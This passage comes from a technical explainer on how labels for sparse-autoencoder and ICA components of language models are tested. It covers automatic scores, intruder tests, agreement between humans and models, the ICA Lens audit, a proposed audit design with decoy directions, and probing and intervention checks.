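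Randomly chosen inactive passages are also easy to reject. The label "sport" would score well for the tight-end component, because few random passages mention sport. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds harder negatives, which are passages where the component is inactive but another with a similar writing vector is active. It also uses separate articles for writing labels and testing them, takes active examples from all four quarters of the component's range, and has two language models test each other's labels.

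Reporting results separately for different parts of the activation range shows where a label stops working. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) does this for SAEs and transcoders, which are similar networks trained to predict a layer's output from its input. The transcoders' labels remained more accurate than the SAEs' at low activations. Testing only the top examples would not have shown this difference.

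An automatic score also needs a baseline, because an SAE that has learned nothing can still score fairly high. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) gave an SAE random weights and adjusted it so that about as many components were active per token as in a trained SAE from Gemma Scope. The random SAE's average detection score was 0.69, only 0.10 below the trained SAE's 0.79.

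Scores averaged over many components are repeatable. When Chanin ran the SAEBench score five times on the same 1,000 components, the average had a standard deviation of 0.002. If the errors of different components are independent, the standard deviation for a single component is about $0.002\times\sqrt{1000} = 0.06$, so a small difference between two components' scores could easily be noise.

van der Ben and colleagues found much larger problems with scores for single components, some of them due to choices that should not matter. When they only reworded the labels, consistent differences between components still accounted for 82 to 93 per cent of the variation in detection scores, but for only about a quarter of the variation in fuzzing scores. The poor agreement between random draws of examples also affects which components look best. For detection, the ten best on one draw overlapped with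 the ten best on another about as much as chance would produce. Anyone who uses a detection score to choose components should therefore score them on several draws.

### Intruder tests

An intruder test checks whether a component's top examples belong together, and it needs no label. Musil and Mareček applied it to ICA of word2vec word embeddings. They showed people four of the most extreme words at one end of a component and an intruder from near the end of another component. If the four words have something in common, people should find the intruder more often than the 20 per cent of the time expected from guessing.

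There were 1,024 tests, one for each end of the 512 components. Three annotators found the intruder in 42 per cent of them on average, compared with 31 per cent for the original word2vec coordinates. The coordinates are a useful control because word2vec's training objective depends only on dot products between vectors, so it doesn't single out any axes. All three annotators chose the correct intruder in 190 of the ICA tests, compared with about 8 expected from guessing, and the same wrong word in 82, compared with about 33.

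The success rate of 42 per cent looks low partly because most components have a pattern at only one end. If a share $p$ of the ends is clear to everyone and people guess on the rest, the success rate is $p + 0.2(1-p)$. Setting this to 42 per cent gives $p = 0.27$, or about 276 ends. If each component has at most one clear end, then 54 per cent of the components have one. The same calculation gives 27 per cent for the word2vec coordinates.

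Musil and Mareček then gave the test to language models. They drew the four words at random from the 20 most extreme, and rotated the word order because GPT-3.5 tended to choose words in certain positions. GPT-3.5 found the intruder for 46 per cent of the ICA ends, 28 per cent of the word2vec ends and 27 per cent of the PCA ends. In a more limited trial, GPT-4 found it for 51 per cent of the ICA ends and 27 per cent of the word2vec ends. The results for people and models therefore both suggest that the ICA components have more coherent extremes than the word2vec coordinates, but people and models may not have succeeded on the same components.

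*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) uses a formula instead of a human reader. The formula compares the distances among the top five words with their distances to an intruder word. This takes little effort, but it only measures whether the words lie close together in the embedding space, which they may do without sharing a property that a person could name.

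Intruder tests cover only a component's extreme activations, and they don't use its label, so a component can pass with any label or none. They are best used early, to decide which components are worth labelling.

### How well automatic scores agree with people

In most recent comparisons, language models and people make similar judgements, but the comparisons are small. For *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated the automatic procedure on 30 SAE components, making 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3 per cent of the time. The resulting scores correlated at only 0.74, so the human scores explain about 55 per cent of the variance in the automatic ones. Agreement can be high while the correlation is lower if people and the model both get most passages right. The differences between components' scores then depend on a few hard passages, where people and the model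 disagree more often.

*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) compares experts' predictions with actual activations. Five medical experts read labels for SAE components of a medical search model and rated how likely each of 30 passages was to activate its component. Their averaged ratings classified 27 passages correctly (90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 74 to 97 per cent), with three misses and no false alarms. The researchers had drawn the components from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the result shows that experts can use the best labels but not whether they can use average ones.

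Other comparisons use ratings instead of predictions. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), people and GPT-4o rated the interpretability of 100 components from 1 to 5, and most ratings differed by less than two points. Two ratings chosen at random would be that close 52 per cent of the time. The researchers call these results indicative and not definitive.

Raw agreement is misleading whenever one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

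$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if each rater kept the same proportions of answers but gave them at random. If two raters each accept 85 per cent of labels, $p_e$ is $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$. Agreement on 80 per cent of labels then gives a kappa of only 0.22.

In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rated the plausibility of automatic interpretations for 40 SAE components, without seeing the automatic scores or each other's ratings. The components included low, middle and high scorers, so the test wasn't limited to the best. Agreement between the annotators was 0.84 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. On whether each interpretation passed or failed, the automatic system agreed with one annotator on 38 components and with the other on 37. This is the best-designed of the rating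 studies, but a plausible interpretation can still predict new activations badly.

### The ICA Lens audit

Liu and Han's audit is the main evidence on labels for ICA components of language models. They drew 50 converged components at random from each of three models, and expert annotators labelled the end of each component that had the strongest example. A high-confidence label explained the behaviour consistently, a medium-confidence label described a clear pattern that was hard to summarise, and a low-confidence label was only partly right.

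| Model | High | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Of the 150 components, 142 received a label, and 127 (85 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 78 to 90 per cent) received one with high confidence. The annotators classed 54 components as responding mainly to particular words, 33 to short phrases, and others to sentence patterns, topics, positions in a document and repetitions of earlier text.

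A second expert then checked the 127 high-confidence labels. For each one, the expert looked at the evidence and the first label, wrote and ran new contrastive prompts, and scored the label from 0 to 10. The expert judged 121 labels supported, 6 partly supported and none rejected, and gave 112 a score of at least 8.

These results make it very unlikely that most ICA components of language models are unreadable. They are weaker evidence for the 85 per cent figure, because several features of the design could have raised it.

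The sample left out components that had not converged. It also represented layers unevenly, because layers with fewer fitted or converged components contributed fewer to the pool. None of the 50 GPT-2 components came from the token embeddings or the last layer. Each component has two ends, and the audit tested only the dominant one, so it covered 150 of 300 ends. The result therefore applies to the dominant ends of converged components, and the success rate for everything ICA returns is probably lower.

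The second auditor saw the first label before testing it. A person who has just read "gaming language" tends to write prompts about games, which can confirm the label without revealing that the component also responds to something else. The auditor also scored the labels leniently. "Scientific research, Citation" received a 9, although the auditor suggested changing it to the final full stop of a title in a scientific reference. "Water, Removed" received an 8 and became "water token". Both revisions are improvements, but someone using the original labels to predict scores would often have been wrong.

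The auditor rejected none of the 127 labels, so the usual 95 per cent upper bound on this auditor's rejection rate is 2.4 per cent. The bound applies to the share of wrong labels only if the auditor would have recognised a wrong one, and the audit included no deliberately wrong labels to test this. The audit did not recheck the 23 components with less confident labels, so we don't know whether the confidence ratings separate good labels from bad ones.

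The most serious gap is that Liu and Han mixed no random or PCA directions into their sample for comparison. Annotators of BERT sentences found patterns for most random directions, so a high success rate alone is little evidence that ICA found anything special. Random directions would probably do worse under Liu and Han's protocol, which is stricter than reading ten sentences, but nobody knows how much worse.

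Six of the eight unclear components had an excess kurtosis below 1.3. Only four other components in the sample had values that low, three with low-confidence labels and one with a high-confidence label. Of the 140 components above 1.3, 126 (90 per cent) had high-confidence labels. Directions with nearly Gaussian scores therefore seem hard to label, which is some indirect evidence that random directions are hard to label too.

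The lowest value, −1.1, is close to the −1.2 of a uniform distribution, which has no tails. A component with this value may track something that varies gradually, but it has no exceptional tokens for a reader to interpret. The cut-off of 1.3 comes from these results, so it needs to be confirmed on a new sample before anyone uses it to discard components.

### Checking public SAE labels

Liu and Han also used ICA components to check labels on Neuronpedia, a website where people browse and label SAE components. For an ICA component, they found the SAE component with the most similar writing vector and compared the two labels.

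In Gemma 2 2B, an SAE component and an ICA component had a cosine similarity of 0.73. Neuronpedia described the SAE component as positive affirmations and encouragement, while Liu and Han had labelled the ICA component "female-centered narrative". Liu and Han tested the SAE component with three sentences. It scored 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who is passionate about books, travel, beauty and cheese, 77.0 on a version about a man, and 40.8 on a sentence about a man who is passionate about cars, football and video games.

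They conclude that the component is closer to a gendered narrative than to encouragement alone. But changing the person's gender lowered the score by 22.5, while changing the interests lowered it by another 36.3. The second drop may still be an effect of gender, because the interests are stereotypically gendered, but it could equally be an effect of topics such as travel and food. All three sentences are enthusiastic, so the test can't measure how much enthusiasm matters. A better test would use both encouraging and discouraging sentences about women and men with the same interests.

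In the other case, from GPT-2 Small, the public label was about numbers and symbols in mathematics or code. The SAE component was also active on repetitive text that wasn't code, so the label was too narrow. Liu and Han proposed the label of the matching ICA component, "conditional repetition", but their audit gave that label low confidence. The two examples show that public labels can be incomplete, but they were hand-picked, so they can't show how often this happens. A different label from another method is a reason to test both labels.

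### A better audit of the same size

An audit of 150 directions could be more informative if they all came from one model and some were decoys that should fail. One possible design uses 120 ICA components and 30 decoys.

1. Fit ICA about ten times with different seeds and documents. Divide the components of one fit into early, middle and late layers, and within each into those that return in nearly every other fit and those that don't. Draw 20 from each of the six groups, whether or not they converged.
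2. Add ten random directions, ten principal components and ten blends, each made by turning one ICA component 45 degrees towards another.
3. Have two people label every direction independently from the same set of documents. They label each end that has a tail, state the range of scores the label covers, and may answer "no pattern".
4. Fix the labels. From then on, nobody may change them.
5. Have other people test the labels on new documents and new contrastive prompts, without knowing the scores or which directions are decoys.

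The raters must not see the kurtosis or the size of the scores while labelling. The largest score of a Gaussian direction over a million tokens is only about 5, so raters who saw the scores could easily tell it from a component that reaches 22. The blends are included because they also have heavy tails. Their lists mix two patterns, so we can use them to check whether raters invent a theme to cover both.

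As a control, about 20 additional tests should pair a component with the label of another component from the same layer. If the testers reject nearly all of these mismatched labels but none of the real ones, that would be evidence that the real labels are accurate.

Thirty decoys are enough to detect a large difference. If 85 per cent of the components and 50 per cent of the decoys pass, the difference is 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19 points. If 70 per cent of the decoys pass instead, the difference is 15 points and the margin is about 18, so the audit could not show that ICA does better. Comparisons between single groups would be rough. If 17 of the 20 components in a group pass, the 95 per cent interval for the pass rate runs from 64 to 95 per cent.

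Because the design samples the same number of components from groups of unequal size, an estimate for the whole model must weight each group by its share of all components. For example, if 80 per cent of components are reproducible, and labels pass for 90 per cent of those and 50 per cent of the others, the overall pass rate is 82 per cent. The unweighted average would be 70 per cent.

A random sample from the range the label covers is enough to estimate precision. Recall is harder to estimate because most labels fit few tokens. Suppose a component scores beyond the cut-off on 1,000 of a million tokens, and 900 of those fit its label. Suppose also that a random sample of 200 of the other tokens contains none that fit. Up to 1.5 per cent of the other tokens, or about 15,000, could still fit the label, so recall could be anywhere from 6 to 100 per cent.

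Testers can search for examples of the concept instead of sampling text at random. If the label is a word, a text search finds every occurrence. If it is a topic such as gaming, they can collect passages from gaming sites, or write their own, and check what share of the relevant tokens score beyond the cut-off. This measures recall only on those passages, so they should be varied.

The two sets of labels also need to be compared, and because raters may describe the same pattern in different words, a third person can judge whether each pair of labels would lead to the same predictions. When raters are asked only whether a component has a pattern at all, kappa is a better summary than raw agreement, since both raters will probably answer "yes" to most components and would often agree by chance.

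The results should be published for each component, with missing checks left visible. For the "after" component, such a record would currently look like this:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Label and end | The word "after", negative end |
| Convergence | Converged |
| Excess kurtosis, fitted data | 298 |
| Contrastive prompts | As predicted on 4 of 4 in the first test |
| Second auditor's score | 10 out of 10, having seen the first label |
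| Return with other seeds or documents | Not reported |
| Precision and recall on new documents | Not reported |
| Same component in an untrained network | Not reported |
| Effect on GPT-2's output | Not reported |

### Whether the network uses the component

A component can have an accurate label and still have no effect on what the network does next. Liu and Han used two SAEBench tests that check more than labels, but neither fully shows whether a component has such an effect.

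Sparse probing measures how much information a few components carry about a category. For each category, such as world news, the test picks the $k$ components whose average scores best separate texts in the category from other texts. It then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on those scores alone. ICA did about as well as public SAEs in all three models and better than PCA. This shows that the information is available in a few components, although the network itself may never use it from there.

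Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) sets the scores of the $N$ components most associated with a category to zero, rebuilds the activations and measures how much worse the probe for that category performs, compared with the probes for other categories. ICA did better than public SAEs when $N$ was small or moderate, but SAEs matched or beat it when $N$ was large. Dictionary size probably explains much of this change. A full ICA fit to Gemma 2 2B has 4,608 features if each end of a component is counted separately, so removing 500 removes 11 per cent of the dictionary, compared with 3 per cent for an SAE with 16,384 components.

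TPP is an intervention, but it measures the effect on probes the researchers trained, not on the network's predictions. A large effect shows that the components can be used to remove a category from the activations with little damage to others.

Chanin tested whether these benchmarks measure what they should. One test used artificial activations with known features, where a good benchmark should give higher scores to SAEs that recover those features better. Sparse probing mostly did, with a rank correlation between score and recovery of 0.48 to 0.87 for categories built from features the SAE was expected to learn. TPP with $N = 10$, the usual setting, had a correlation of −0.03. In another test, on Gemma 2 2B, TPP scores with $N = 500$ got worse as SAEs trained for longer.

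TPP was also noisy. With $N = 50$, the scores of two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by about 0.083 for the difference to be reliable, and the average score was only 0.094. Chanin recommends not using TPP at all. A related test, which removes a misleading association from a probe, did no better. At its usual setting, it ranked a perfect decomposition below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

This weakens the TPP result for ICA, particularly as ICA's advantage appears at small values of $N$, where the noise is greatest relative to the score. Liu and Han know of Chanin's findings and advise against relying on TPP alone. However, ICA had the advantage in all three models, which noise is unlikely to produce. Chanin also tested only SAEs, so the exact thresholds may not apply to ICA. The probing result is more reliable, but it needs a baseline too, because probes on an SAE with random weights reached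 an accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.86 for a trained one.

Chanin also shuffled an SAE's writing vectors among its components. The probing and label scores did not change, because they depend only on when components are active, but the TPP score fell from 0.046 to 0.004. A label that passes every test on new text is therefore evidence only about the reading vector. Someone who wants to change the network's behaviour by adding the writing vector needs separate evidence that adding it has the intended effect.

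A direct test changes a single component's score and looks at the network's own output, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for groups of SAE components. Because ICA Lens divides each activation by its length before fitting, changing the score of component $j$ from $s_j$ to $s^*$ means replacing $x$ with

$$x' = x + \|x\|\,(s^* - s_j)\,w_j.$$

To test the "after" component, one could run the sentence about homework, change the score at "after" from −22.4 to −1.0, and run the later layers on the changed activations. If those layers use the component, the next-word probabilities should move towards those for the sentence with "when", and should move further than they do after changes of the same length in random directions. Repeating this on many sentences would show whether the effect is consistent. If the probabilities did not move, the component might still matter, because the later layers could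 be using other components that also carry information about the word.
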